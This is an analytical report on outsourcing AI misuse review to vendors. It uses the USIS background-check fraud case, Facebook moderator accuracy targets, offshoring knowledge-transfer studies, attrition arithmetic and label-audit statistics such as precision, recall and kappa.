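The drawback of hourly pay is that the client bears the cost of slow work. At $20 an hour, the client pays $4 a case if reviewers close 5 cases an hour, but $6.67 if they close 3. If the client responds by threatening to drop any vendor that closes fewer than 10 an hour, it will get hasty work again, even though it isn't paying by the case.

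All these figures assume that auditors recognize every error they see and that the vendor cannot influence what they look at. The US government's experience with a contractor called USIS suggests the second assumption is risky.

### USIS and the missing reviews

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) checked the backgrounds of people who wanted federal jobs or security clearances, more than two million a year at the time. In 1996 it turned its investigations office into a private company, U.S. Investigations Services (USIS), and hired it to do the work. USIS investigators interviewed applicants and their friends, searched records and wrote reports, which other agencies used to decide whom to trust. This work is closer to misuse investigation than driving an ambulance is, though a background check follows a more fixed plan.

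The Justice Department's *United States' Complaint* (2014) describes the terms of OPM's contract with USIS. OPM paid $95 to $2,500 for each investigation, depending on type, and usually allowed 60 to 90 days. A USIS reviewer had to check every report before the company submitted it, and the contract barred USIS from submitting substandard reports for payment. OPM paid 90 percent of the price on submission and the rest when it closed the case, according to the House Oversight Committee Democratic staff's *Contracting Out Security Clearance Investigations* (2014). USIS could also earn a yearly bonus for timeliness, quality and management.

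A reviewer who approved a report marked it "Review Complete" in OPM's computer system. Once the last report in a case was marked, the system released the case to OPM, which then owed USIS the first payment. The government alleged that from March 2008 to at least September 2012, USIS marked reports "Review Complete" when no one had reviewed them. Staff called this "dumping" or "flushing".

According to the complaint, staff at an office in western Pennsylvania at first counted the reports that reviewers had not reached by the end of the day and released them by hand. Later they used a program called Blue Zone, which could mark a large batch at once. As the company's monthly goals rose, they released unreviewed reports throughout the day. They ranked reports by risk and released the simplest first, such as those with a single records check. The Center for Public Integrity noted that some of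 the reports marked as reviewed had never been opened.

The government accused senior managers of directing this. It alleged that the chief executive set revenue goals and the chief financial officer worked out how many cases staff had to review or dump to reach them. House staff found that at least 75 percent of senior executives' personal bonuses depended on earnings and revenue. The government alleged that USIS dumped at least 665,000 cases in total, about 40 percent of those it handled in the period.

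Meanwhile, the figures OPM could see were excellent. In January 2011, USIS reported that it was submitting 99 percent of cases on time. OPM awarded the company $16 million in bonuses for fiscal years 2008 to 2011.

In April 2011 OPM noticed that four USIS employees had released 13,113 reports in one week, or one every 44 seconds for each employee, assuming a 40-hour week. When OPM asked for an explanation, USIS blamed a "gap" in OPM's systems for cases submitted by mistake and proposed that OPM give it more control over when to submit them. The alleged dumping went on for another 17 months.

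Blake Percival, who was the USIS director of fieldwork services, says the company fired him in June 2011 because he refused to dump cases. He sued the following month under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and receive a share of any money recovered. The Justice Department joined his suit in 2013.

Under a second contract, USIS staff did the final review of many cases for OPM, including some that USIS itself had investigated. The government alleged that USIS employees worked out which types of case OPM's own staff were likely to examine and avoided dumping those. It is less certain that they learned this through the second contract. Merton Miller, who ran investigations at OPM, told House staff that there had been an opportunity but "I don't know for a fact."

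Government Executive's *Top Contractor for Background Checks Charged With Fraud* (2014) reports replies from USIS and OPM. USIS attributed the allegations to "a small group of individuals over a specific time period" and said it had appointed new leaders and tightened its controls. An OPM spokesman accepted that USIS had not followed one step but insisted that all 665,000 cases had gone through later reviews, by OPM and by the agencies that received them. This is less reassuring than it sounds because USIS employees did some of OPM's reviews.

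USIS and its parent company, which had filed for bankruptcy in February 2015, settled the case that August without a court deciding it. They gave up at least $30 million in payments that they said OPM owed them. In return, the Justice Department released them from liability and stated that the claims against them were "allegations only". Washington Technology's *$30M settlement brings close to USIS saga* (2015) points out that USIS paid the government nothing and admitted no guilt.

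The evidence that USIS skipped reviews on a large scale is good, because OPM conceded it and had records of four people releasing thousands of reports. The role of senior executives is still an allegation, and the most detailed account of it is a partisan House report, which Democratic staff wrote in reply to a Republican report that focused on OPM's failings. Nobody has shown how many unsuitable people received a clearance because of a skipped review.

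The contract explicitly required a review of every report. But OPM paid based on a mark that USIS could make itself, and the consequences took years to arrive. The $30 million comes to about $45 for each dumped case, less than half the lowest price OPM paid for an investigation.

### Facebook's accuracy targets

Facebook's arrangements with its vendors are closer to what an AI company would use. For *The secret lives of Facebook moderators in America* (2019), the technology journalist Casey Newton interviewed a dozen current and former employees of one vendor, Cognizant, at its Phoenix site. Newton reported that Facebook told its vendors to put accuracy above everything else and set a target of 95 percent. The Phoenix site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s.

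A moderator whom Newton calls Miguel reviewed up to 400 posts a day and spent less than 30 seconds on each. He had no quota, but managers asked him to explain when his count fell into the 200s. Facebook randomly picked 50 or 60 of his 1,500 or so weekly decisions for audit. Another Cognizant employee checked them, and Facebook's own staff checked some of that person's work. Removing a post for the wrong reason counted as an error. Miguel could make two or three errors a week in the sample before his job was at risk.

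Four months later, Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, summarizing Newton's second article, reported that Cognizant's Tampa site regularly missed a higher target of 98 percent. Packt Hub describes that target as a term of Cognizant's contract. It would allow a moderator about one error a week in a sample of the same size. It is unclear whether Facebook had raised its target or set different ones for different sites.

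Former Tampa and Phoenix moderators who sued both companies gave a third figure in their *Amended Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (Garrett, Roberts, Dixon and colleagues, 2020). They alleged that Facebook wanted an overall error rate below 1 percent and every user report reviewed within 24 hours, and that it had set expected review times for different types of content.

The score measured whether moderators agreed with the auditor. Miguel pointed out that if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, it counted as a correct decision. Newton made the same point in a Fresh Air interview, *For Facebook Content Moderators, Traumatizing Material Is A Job Hazard* (2019). Moderators had good reason to work on the score itself, and they appealed against errors to "get the point back". One auditor told Newton that moderators had waited for him in the parking lot and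 threatened to beat him up unless he changed his ruling.

Asking questions did not raise the score. Every moderator Newton asked said that Cognizant's managers discouraged staff from raising issues with Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying it. So staff made up their own rules. When Facebook's standards did not clearly cover images of erotic choking, a team leader decided to allow them unless the fingers pressed into the skin. If an AI company's vendor behaved this way, the company would not learn that its fraud rules had a gap.

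In a reply to the *New York Times*, Facebook (2018) had already said that reviewers had no quotas, that their pay did not depend on how much they reviewed, and that it encouraged them to take the time they needed. This is compatible with most of what Newton found, because managers can press people about their numbers without a formal quota. It also leaves open how Facebook paid the vendors, whose managers pressed the reviewers.

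Newton's first article included a Facebook spokeswoman's view that the moderators' stories did not reflect the daily experience of most contractors. Cognizant promised to look into the safety and management problems he had described. In *Our Commitment to Our Content Reviewers*, Osofsky (2019) wrote for Facebook that the company held weekly calls and regular performance reviews with vendors and visited their sites. After the Tampa article, Cognizant told Business Insider India that it worked hard to provide "a safe, clean and supportive work environment". This statement addressed the complaints about the offices but not those about the targets.

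In May of that year, Gale and Chandra (2019) announced in *An Update on Compensating and Supporting Facebook's Contractors* that Facebook was making its contracts consistent, with "quality-focused incentives" and a ban on subcontracting. They did not explain how the incentives worked, so it is impossible to tell whether vendors had more reason to be careful or only more reason to agree with the auditor.

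### Clauses that address these failures

OpenAI's *Professional services security measures*, updated in June 2026, show how an AI company might word some protections. They apply to subcontractors that provide services such as consulting and implementation to OpenAI or on its behalf. There is no evidence that they bind OpenAI's moderation vendors, and they cover data security, not the quality of judgements.

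They let OpenAI or its auditor examine a subcontractor's documents, evidence and premises during the contract and for a year afterwards. The extra year would be useful in misuse review, where a wrong label can take months to discover. But OpenAI has to give reasonable notice, which gives the subcontractor time to fix or hide problems. Facebook's 2019 program, by contrast, included unannounced visits.

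The right of audit in a moderation contract should cover both finished labels and records of how reviewers reached them. OpenAI's measures require subcontractors to keep security logs for at least a year and to be able to trace privileged actions to a named person or an approved service account. OPM caught the four USIS employees through records of this kind. An AI company that runs the review platform itself can see how long each conversation was open, so it doesn't have to rely on a vendor's mark that someone has read it.

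The company can also withhold more of the price than OPM's 10 percent until its own employees have checked a sample of cases. The vendor should have no say in choosing the sample and should never do the final check on its own work. OPM gave all final reviews to federal employees in February 2014, and the House Democratic staff wanted Congress to forbid one contractor from holding both kinds of contract.

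The contract needs to pay for escalation separately. Suppose a vendor is paid $4 a case, and a careful reviewer suspects that a love letter comes from a larger crew and takes half an hour to write up her reasons. The vendor loses $10 of income, or $20 if it had expected her to hurry. The client can remove the loss by paying for that half hour at $20 an hour and leaving it out of her average handling time. A bonus for each escalation would be a mistake, because the vendor would then pass on every doubtful case and overwhelm the investigators.

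The contract should state that the AI company owns the notes reviewers make. OpenAI's measures treat anything a subcontractor "generates" for OpenAI in connection with its services as confidential data, which would cover a reviewer's notes on the oil platform letters. But confidentiality only stops the vendor from sharing the notes. By default, the subcontractor must keep confidential data for seven years and then destroy it. A better clause for this work would require reviewers to write their notes in the AI company's system and the vendor to hand over any other notes before its contract ends.

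Vendors sometimes stop doing this work. Cognizant gave up this kind of content moderation because, its chief executive said, it was "not in line with our strategic vision". St. Pete Catalyst reported that the company expected the decision to affect about 6,000 of its workers. A notice period long enough to train replacements would protect the client, since staff turnover is already a problem during a contract.

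Limits on subcontracting keep the work with the firm that the client chose and can inspect. If a vendor passes cases to a cheaper firm, that firm must also make its profit from the same $4, and its reviewers are one step further from the people who wrote the rules. Under OpenAI's measures, a subcontractor needs written approval before giving another firm access to OpenAI's data, and that firm must meet equally strict safeguards. The subcontractor must also name everyone who will do the work at least 15 days before the work starts and report any change within 24 hours.

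The same people may not do similar work for another AI lab at the same time unless OpenAI agrees. A similar rule in a moderation contract would protect secrets but reduce the vendor's flexibility somewhat. The vendor could still move its forty Vietnamese speakers to another AI company when a surge ended, but it could not split their week between two companies.

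## Passing on knowledge and keeping it when people leave

Suppose the forty Vietnamese speakers are starting work. They know the language and may have moderated posts for other clients, but they have not seen the AI company's fraud rules or heard of the engineer on the oil platform. They can learn part of what they need from the written rules. The rest is *tacit knowledge*, which people use but have not written down and often cannot. For example, an experienced reviewer may sense that a love letter answers the victim's doubts too smoothly, without being able to turn that into a rule.

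Some of the most detailed research on teaching a vendor's staff is about banks that handed software work to engineers in India. Misuse review is fairly similar, because newcomers to both jobs have to learn one client's peculiar system from experts who find it hard to explain. But engineers have months to learn and can usually see whether a program runs, while reviewers label dozens of conversations a day and may never find out which labels were wrong.

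### From the rulebook to independent work

Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008), in *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*, studied six projects at a German financial company, all with Indian vendors, through 27 interviews with people on both sides. In every project, the client had costs beyond the vendor's fees. In one, which rebuilt the current-account system, the company planned for the vendor to do 60 percent of the work, but a manager estimated that the company's own staff did 70 percent. The manager of another project needed three more people to coordinate the vendor's staff in Germany, which added about 600,000 euros.

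Nobody at the company had tracked the hours, so these figures are recollections, and Dibbern and colleagues could only rate each project's extra costs from low to high. They also chose both expensive and cheap projects, so the six don't show how often offshoring disappoints. Among the six, extra costs were highest where the vendor had to learn the most about the company. The account system, for example, was over 25 years old and followed business rules that the business unit no longer knew about. A project of mostly standard upgrades cost little extra, partly because two of the vendor's people had worked with the company before.

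The problems arose mostly because the vendors' engineers, though willing and hard-working, didn't understand the client's business well enough, so the client's staff had to explain it and check and correct the engineers' work. An AI company would have to do the same even with a perfect contract. It would have little to teach contractors about reviewing a spam queue but a great deal about investigating fraud crews, so the work that is hardest to specify in a contract would also be the most expensive to hand over.

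A client can try to avoid the teaching by writing more precise instructions that the vendor can follow without knowing the reasons for them. One manager in the German study was satisfied with this approach for clearly defined processes but not for creative work. Another guessed that only 60 percent of what the vendor needed to know about a payment system was written down. In misuse review, a rule that a request for customs fees under a false identity is fraud lets a newcomer label the customs letter correctly on her first day. The rule doesn't help her if the next letter has the engineer asking for money for surgery instead.

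*Learning Software Maintenance Tasks in Offshoring Projects* (Krancher and Dibbern, 2012) examines what newcomers should do once they have read the rules. Krancher and Dibbern followed five handovers at a Swiss bank, each to one engineer from an Indian vendor, and divided them into 63 periods according to what the engineer was doing to learn. They then rated how demanding each period was and, where they had enough information, how much the engineer learned. They theorized that people can handle only two or three new pieces of information at once, and that someone who has to handle more may still finish the task but will learn little from it.

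The engineers learned most from real or realistic tasks of moderate difficulty. Which handover a period belonged to explained 11 percent of the variation in learning. Adding whether the engineer was working on a real task raised this to 42 percent, and adding how far the difficulty was from moderate raised it to 52 percent. These figures are less reliable than they look because all the periods came from just five people. Only about 6 percent of the periods involved no real task, so the comparison with reading documents or sitting through presentations is based on very few cases. However, interviews with the engineers and their teachers supported the same conclusions.

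Krancher and Dibbern count studying a past solution or watching an expert at work as a real task, so their findings can help in planning the early stages of a handover. A new reviewer might read the rules for a day and then study a dozen closed cases with the reasons for each label, including the four love letters that reviewers had labeled "no violation". Next she shadows an experienced reviewer who thinks aloud. After that she completes half-finished work. An employee could mark the suspicious passages and leave her to choose the rule and the label, much as an expert at the bank might design a change and leave the engineer to build it.

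Once she can do that, she labels whole conversations herself, and someone rereads every label before it takes effect. She should start with obvious customs letters and move on to love letters later, because the difficulty of a task did more to overload the engineers than a lack of documents or presentations did, though their prior expertise mattered most. When she is reliable, she works independently and someone rereads only a sample of her labels.

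The client probably has to run the early stages of the handover itself. In *Knowledge transfer in software-maintenance offshore outsourcing*, a thesis based on eight cases, Krancher (2013) concluded that the choice of tasks may matter more than how much information the client shares. New vendor staff may be unable to direct their own learning or afraid to try, so he suggests that the client take control at first and then gradually withdraw. *Governing individual learning in the transition phase of software maintenance offshoring*, which draws on four projects, similarly found that low trust and expertise can keep engineers from managing their own learning.

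One German project manager noticed that the vendor's staff never told him when they did not understand something, so he had them explain the material back to him. He attributed their silence to culture. Dibbern and colleagues largely agree, though they acknowledge that German researchers may be biased on this point. Culture may not be needed to explain the silence, since Cognizant's American moderators in Phoenix also held back questions they had for Facebook, because their managers feared annoying the client.

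Experienced staff can also be reluctant to teach. A manager at the Swiss bank reported that overworked experts sometimes kept tasks for themselves because doing them was quicker than explaining them in a foreign language. AI companies turn to vendors when their own staff can't read all the flagged conversations, which is also when those staff have the least time to teach. Unless a company sets aside hours for teaching, newcomers are likely to get little beyond the rulebook.

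### Getting new patterns back to the AI company

Once the vendor's reviewers work independently, they start to learn things that the people who trained them don't know. They are the first to see that a scam crew has changed its fake persona from an engineer to a surgeon, or that it now asks for gift cards. The policy team needs this information before it can change the rules, and the engineers who maintain the classifier need it too.

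Participants in Blackwell's 2022 workshops described how such knowledge fails to spread within social media companies. One said that moderators "notice all the trends" but feel they have no voice. A data scientist said that companies keep contractors apart, so other staff can't see what they do. Sarah Roberts, the UCLA researcher, had the impression on visits to vendors that employees did not feel free to speak, perhaps because of pressure from their managers. She added that people who see only fragments of the work may not understand the questions toolmakers ask them.

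The client's employees may have little reason to listen. Anne Disabato, a former product manager at Facebook, called working with the outsourcing sites grueling and time-consuming, and said that performance reviews rewarded new features instead. Another participant worked unpaid with groups in several countries to compile lists of homophobic and transphobic terms for Facebook, but never saw the company apply them, and people who get no response eventually stop reporting what they find.

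These accounts come mostly from people who managed, visited or studied vendors. Blackwell acknowledges that her sample lacks workers in the most precarious jobs, so she has little direct evidence of what outsourced reviewers tried to pass on. The workshops also predate the large chatbots, but the obstacles they describe would exist in any company whose reviewers work for another firm and whose product teams get promoted for launching things.

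An AI company can make someone responsible for getting what reviewers learn back to the company, as OpenAI did when it advertised for a program manager. Reviewers need a button for reporting a new pattern, paid time to describe it, and a named employee who has to reply. The reply should go to every reviewer on the queue, since the others are likely to see the same pattern. The company should also check how many reports led to a change in the rules, because reports can pile up without anyone acting on them.

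### How the AI company loses its own skill

A company that no longer reads its own flagged conversations may get worse at other work that depended on reading them. The best measurement of this effect comes from patents. *The Hidden Costs of Outsourcing* (Reitzig and Wagner, 2010) studied about 500 European companies from 1980 to 2001. Some used their own staff to apply for patents, others hired outside law firms, and many did both.

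Before writing a patent application, someone has to search for earlier inventions, and the search teaches them what competitors are working on. That knowledge is useful later if the company wants to challenge a competitor's patent. Under European rules, it has nine months after the patent is granted to file an opposition, which asks the patent office to revoke the patent. To meet that deadline, the company has to notice the patent and know the field well enough to argue against it. An outside lawyer may come across the competitor during a search but doesn't know the client's wider plans well enough to see why the competitor matters.

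Reitzig and Wagner compared each company with itself in years when it outsourced more or less of its filing. They adjusted for the number and quality of applications, the company's fields, and whether it also hired outside lawyers for oppositions. Moving from doing all the filing in-house to outsourcing all of it was associated with a 27 percent drop in oppositions. But the share of applications that succeeded rose with outsourcing, so the outside lawyers were better at the task they were hired for. A manager who looked only at success rates would have thought that outsourcing was going well.

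The drop may not be entirely due to lost skill. The study counts the oppositions companies filed, not the good targets they overlooked, and a company losing interest in patents might both dismiss its patent staff and file fewer oppositions. Comparing each company with itself over time doesn't rule this out, because it removes only the differences between companies that stay constant. But lost skill is a plausible explanation, and interviews with patent experts supported it.

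Misuse review has a similar by-product. An employee who labels fraud conversations learns how scammers are currently using the model, and she uses that knowledge when she rewrites a rule or decides what the next classifier should catch. If a vendor does all the labeling, the people who write the rules may gradually lose that knowledge, even if the vendor's labels are very accurate. The 27 percent figure can't be used to estimate how fast this would happen at an AI company.

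Keeping some of the work in-house helps modestly. Companies whose own staff filed patents in the same mix of technical fields as their outside lawyers filed about 7 percent more oppositions than companies that outsourced whole fields. This result was also less stable when Reitzig and Wagner varied their method. It suggests that an AI company should keep a share of every queue rather than, say, all the violence cases and none of the fraud cases. Employees who review a sample of the vendor's fraud labels would stay in practice while checking its work.

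Some outsourcing may improve a company's skills. According to *Balancing Internal and External Knowledge Acquisition* (2010), innovating firms in Germany that outsourced some of their research and development innovated more, but beyond a certain point, further outsourcing was associated with less innovation. A threat intelligence vendor that tracks scammers across many services could teach an AI company things it would not find in its own logs, but the company benefits only if it still has people who can use that information.

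### When the people who know leave

This teaching helps only while the people who received it stay. *Attrition*, the share of a workforce that leaves in a year, varies widely between vendors. One vendor's manager told Dibbern and colleagues that his firm lost 7 to 8 percent of its staff a year, while the Indian average was about 30 percent. He had an obvious interest in making his firm look good, and the figures were for software engineers in a booming job market, not moderators.

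Client staff complained about turnover in four of the six German projects because they had to teach the same things again to each new arrival. One manager said an employee who had acquired valuable knowledge "was gone for good". Much of this burden fell on the clients, which gave the vendors less reason to prevent turnover. Suppose an AI company's vendor has 40 reviewers, and teaching each replacement takes 60 hours of a company employee's time, at $60 an hour. The company spends $72,000 a year on this teaching if annual attrition is 50 percent, and $28,800 if it is 20 percent. A contract that charges the vendor for those hours gives it a reason to keep people.

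Many of the people who left the German projects still worked for the vendor, which had moved them to other clients. One vendor staffed a new project with experienced people from what it called a center of excellence and later replaced them with less experienced local staff. Another said that its engineers should expect to move between projects to gain experience. An attrition figure for the whole vendor doesn't include these moves, so the client should ask how many people have left its own queue.

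Low turnover did not guarantee low handover costs, either. The account system had a stable team but some of the highest extra costs, because there was so much to learn. Vendors also see advantages in turnover. One told the researchers, "We do not want to avoid attrition," because the firm needed fresh people.

Hiring employees instead of using a vendor would not solve the problem by itself. Blackwell's participants reported burnout and frequent departures among both moderators and technology companies' own safety staff. A former Meta researcher said many people on some of these teams at Facebook lasted no more than a year. Another participant, Robyn Caplan of the research institute Data & Society, described companies hiring experienced people away from one another. An AI company therefore has to compare the vendor's attrition with its own.

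The invented romance scam shows how much the rate matters. Three people at the vendor helped take down the oil platform crew and know its habits. After 18 months the crew returns with new accounts, new cards and a surgeon in place of the engineer. If a share *a* of the staff leaves each year, the chance that any one of the three is still there is

*r = (1 − a)^1.5*

and the chance that at least one of them is still there is

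*1 − (1 − r)³*

| | 50% leave each year | 20% leave each year |
|---|---:|---:|
| A given person is still there | 35% | 72% |
| At least one of the three is still there | 73% | 98% |
| All three are still there | 4% | 37% |

At the higher rate, the chance that at least one person who knew the crew remains is 73 percent. To bring it back up to 98 percent, the vendor would have needed nine people on the original case instead of three.

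The calculation assumes that everyone is equally likely to leave and that people leave independently of one another. If most departures are new hires who quit within weeks, people who have worked on a big case are more likely to stay than calculated. Departures with a shared cause have the opposite effect. If there is a one in five chance that the AI company changes vendors during the 18 months and everyone leaves at once, the 98 percent falls to 78 percent.

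A team can also miss a returning crew when someone who remembers it still works there. Suppose the queue has 60 reviewers, only one of whom worked on the old case, and the software assigns each flagged letter to a reviewer at random. If the returning crew produces eleven flagged letters, she has about a 17 percent chance of seeing at least one. What she remembers is of little use to the other 59 unless she has recorded it where they can find it.

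### Keeping a record without keeping the conversations

The old letters would be the obvious record, but a vendor's reviewers may not have access to them, since OpenAI's moderation platform keeps flagged samples only during the review. OpenAI's list of sub-processors doesn't include how long OpenAI itself keeps them, so an OpenAI investigator may be able to look up letters that a TaskUs reviewer no longer can. If the crew comes back after 18 months, a reviewer who half remembers the wording can't open the old case on the platform to compare. Under the 55-day retention schedule of Google's Gemini API, the letters would have been deleted about 16 months earlier.

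There are good privacy reasons for this. A flagged conversation may belong to a novelist who has done nothing wrong, and in a real scam it contains the replies of a victim who agreed to share them only with her supposed fiancé. Each copy at another firm gives a thief or a curious employee another way to get at the conversation. European data protection law also requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and they could justify keeping almost anything if the chance of recognizing someone next year counted as a need.

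Limiting what the vendor can store also benefits the AI company, because the vendor has less to take with it when the contract ends. But this works only if the company builds its own record while the case is still open and the letters are still available.

A case file can preserve most of what matters without keeping the conversations. For the oil platform crew, it would describe the method step by step, from the widowed engineer to the customs fee, and explain how these letters differed from a novelist's. It would also record early mistakes, such as judging four letters harmless, and the reason for reversing each label. An investigator can write an imitation letter to show the style instead of keeping a real one. The file should also name the people who worked on the case, since some of them may still be available to answer questions.

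Phone numbers, payment cards and photographs are harder to handle because they identify people, some of them innocent, like the Danish dentist and the flatmate who borrowed the phone. The company can store a digital fingerprint of a photograph, which software can match against new uploads without displaying the image. For phone numbers and payment cards, it needs a stated purpose, restricted access and a deletion date. If it deletes them after 12 months, a crew that returns after 18 months with the same phone will escape the automatic match, and someone will have to recognize its method.

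The classifier is another kind of record. If engineers trained it on the corrected labels, it can flag similar letters long after the company has deleted the originals. But it gives only a score, so a new investigator can't learn from it that the last crew used eleven accounts, or that closing them one at a time would have warned the crew.

The software research is a reason not to rely on files alone. Krancher favors keeping knowledge with people over writing it down, at least where the software is fairly complex and specific to the client. Krancher and Dibbern (2020), in *Knowledge Transfer in Software Maintenance Outsourcing*, likewise found that engineers learned an unfamiliar system by working on real or realistic tasks while an expert guided them. Still, in three of the five handovers in the 2012 study, a coach from the bank sat with the participants and helped them write down the expert's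 knowledge.

Case files can pass on knowledge and preserve it when people leave, if the company uses them for training. A new investigator could use the oil platform file to work out which accounts in an invented set belong together. This teaches the old case to people who never worked on it. It also tests the file, because if newcomers can't solve the exercise with its help, the file is missing something.

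### Changing vendors or bringing the work in-house

When a vendor gives up the work, as Cognizant did, the client can lose the entire workforce at once. The client keeps the written rules, which it owns, but loses the ones team leaders made up themselves, like the one in Phoenix on images of choking. It may never have known that it depended on them.

The new vendor could hire the old vendor's reviewers, but this does not always happen. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, report that Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi and Sonia Kgomo both lost their jobs when their project moved from the vendor Sama to Majorel, shortly before their contracts were due to expire. They had moderated Facebook content since 2019 and 2021. Both women are officers of a moderators' union and among the paper's authors, and they consider their dismissal retaliation for their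 advocacy. Whatever the reason, Facebook's moderation lost two experienced people when newcomers most needed experienced colleagues to learn from.

An AI company can make it easier for reviewers to move with the work. Its contract can forbid the outgoing vendor from stopping staff who want to join the new one, and can let staff share confidential information with the reviewers who take over their queue. Pidoux and colleagues found that data workers in Africa are typically on short-term contracts, so the company should also ask the outgoing vendor not to let reviewers' contracts lapse during the handover.

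When the reviewers stay with the outgoing vendor, they have to teach their replacements. Two of the Swiss bank's handovers worked this way, with the outgoing vendor's engineers as the main teachers and a bank employee also taking part in each. An outgoing vendor has little to gain from teaching well, since it has already lost the contract and wants its best people on other work. The client can pay for the teaching separately and hold back part of the final payment until the new reviewers pass a test on cases they haven't seen.

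*Managing Knowledge Transfer in Software-Maintenance Outsourcing Transitions* (2014) suggests that a longer overlap between experts and newcomers may prevent the vicious circles that can hold up a handover. It also recommends choosing vendor staff with experience of related work. Overlap has a large upfront cost but can add little to the price of each case. If an AI company pays for 60 extra reviewers for six weeks, at 40 hours a week and $20 an hour, the overlap costs $288,000. Sixty careful reviewers who each close five cases an hour get through about 600,000 cases in a working year of 2,000 hours, so over a three-year contract the overlap adds 16 cents to the $4 price of a case.

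A company can also split each queue between two vendors, so that if one leaves, the other still has people who know the work. OpenAI lists two moderation vendors, though the list doesn't show whether they share queues. But a company that splits queues has to teach everything twice and watch for differences in how the two vendors interpret the rules.

Bringing the work in-house needs the same preparation, and is harder if the company has stopped doing the work altogether. Reitzig and Wagner suspect that companies forget faster than they learn, mainly because of staff turnover, and their evidence includes research on franchises by Darr, Argote and Epple. An AI company that has outsourced its whole fraud queue for three years may have nobody left who can train the new employees or tell whether the vendor is passing on good or bad habits. Hiring some of the vendor's reviewers would help, though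 the vendor may try to prevent this in the contract.

The same applies when software replaces a vendor, as Meta plans for much of its moderation. Engineers can train the new system on the vendor's labels, but a label such as "no violation" doesn't include the reviewer's reasons. When the system later makes a strange mistake, the reviewers who could say whether it came from their labels may already have left, so engineers should ask them about doubtful labels before they go.

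## Checking the quality of vendors' labels

When a vendor's reviewer mistakenly labels a scammer's love letter "no violation", the error can affect more than that scammer's account. If the AI company trains its next classifier on the label, the classifier scores similar letters lower, so fewer of them reach reviewers, who then have fewer chances to notice the error. The company's statistics also undercount fraud, which may lead managers to move reviewers to other work.

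If a vendor wrongly labels a novelist's activity as fraud, the novelist loses his account. He can complain, which gives the company some chance of finding the error. Until it does, the label inflates the fraud figures and trains the classifier to flag other novelists.

Social networks have used labels in these ways for years. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020), a survey from Facebook's AI researchers, calls reviewers' labels crucial to training the models that enforce a network's rules. In the process it describes, the network removes a post if several reviewers agree that it breaks the rules. This protects users from one careless reviewer, but not from a mistake that all the reviewers make.

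### Accuracy, precision, recall and agreement

In an invented example, a vendor's reviewer labels 10,000 flagged chats in a year, and 500 of them are real violations.

| | Real violations | Harmless chats | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| She marks as violations | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| She marks as harmless | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Her *recall* is 90 percent, because she catches 450 of the 500 violations. She also clears 95 percent of the harmless chats. Her *accuracy*, the share of all her labels that are correct, is 94.75 percent, slightly less than the 95 percent she would get by labeling every chat harmless. Her *precision*, the share of the chats she flags that are real violations, is only 49 percent, because she flags 475 harmless chats along with the 450 violations. If the company banned the user behind every chat she flagged, more than half of the bans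 would be mistakes.

Precision also depends on the share of unsafe items in the queue. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that 2.7 percent of randomly chosen posts on the social network Bluesky were unsafe, compared with 83.7 percent of the posts that Bluesky's moderation system had acted on. If the invented reviewer had the same recall and wrongly flagged the same share of harmless items in both sets, its precision would be 33 percent on the random posts and 99 percent on the others. Two vendors with equally good reviewers can therefore get very different scores, so a precision target in a contract makes sense only for a particular queue.

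False alarms distort statistics in the same way. At the image-sharing site Pinterest, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, estimate what share of the content people see breaks a rule. If the true share is *θ*, recall is *r*, and labelers wrongly mark a share *f* of harmless items, then

*measured share = rθ + f(1 − θ)*

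For the invented reviewer this is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0925. The company would report that 9.25 percent of flagged chats are violations, almost twice the true share. If it knows *r* and *f*, it can recover the true share: (0.0925 − 0.05) ÷ (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.05. The distortion grows as violations become rarer. Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1 percent of views go to violating content, wrongly marking 0.1 percent of the other views as violations makes about half of the measured violations false.

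All these measures require someone to know the right answers. *Cohen's kappa* does not, because it compares two reviewers with each other. If they agree on a share *pₒ* of items and would agree on a share *pₑ* by chance, then

*κ = (pₒ − pₑ) ÷ (1 − pₑ)*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two reviewers each mark 500 of 10,000 chats as violations and agree on 95 percent of all chats. If they had each marked 5 percent at random, both would have marked 0.25 percent of the chats and both would have cleared 90.25 percent, so they would have agreed on 90.5 percent by chance. Kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. It is this low because only 250 of the 500 chats each reviewer marked were also marked by the other.

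### Choosing which labels to audit

An auditor could check the hypothetical reviewer's work by rereading a random sample of 400 of her decisions. This would estimate her overall error rate to within about 2 percentage points. But only about 20 of the 400 chats will contain violations, so the estimate of her recall (the share of violations she catches) could be off by about 13 points in either direction. If she caught 18 of the 20, her true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 percent, so the AI company couldn't tell whether she misses one violation in twenty or one in four.

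An audit can also go wrong if its sample isn't random. For *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), an AI model classified how people treat chatbots, and an author reread a tenth of the items in each task without seeing the model's labels. In one task the author estimated precision at 16.4 percent, but with so few items the true figure could have been anywhere from 8.9 to 28.3 percent. In another, the file was not in random order. Five of its seven true positives were in the first 22 rows, so the author's sample contained too many of them. This was an accident, but a vendor that chooses the order of its labels could skew an audit the same way on purpose.

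The auditor can get a more precise estimate by sampling separately from the chats the reviewer marked as violations and the chats she cleared. If the auditor checks 200 of the 925 marked chats, the company learns her precision to within about 7 points, compared with about 16 in the random audit. Missed violations are harder to find because they make up only 50 of the 9,075 cleared chats, so a random sample of 200 cleared chats would contain about one.

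Pinterest uses a classifier's risk scores to sample more heavily from items that are more likely to be violations. It corrects for this by giving more weight to items that were less likely to be selected, so an item with a one in five chance counts as five items. Every item has at least a small chance of selection, so the sample can still include violations that the classifier scores as low-risk. In three policy areas, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples of the same size drawn without the scores.

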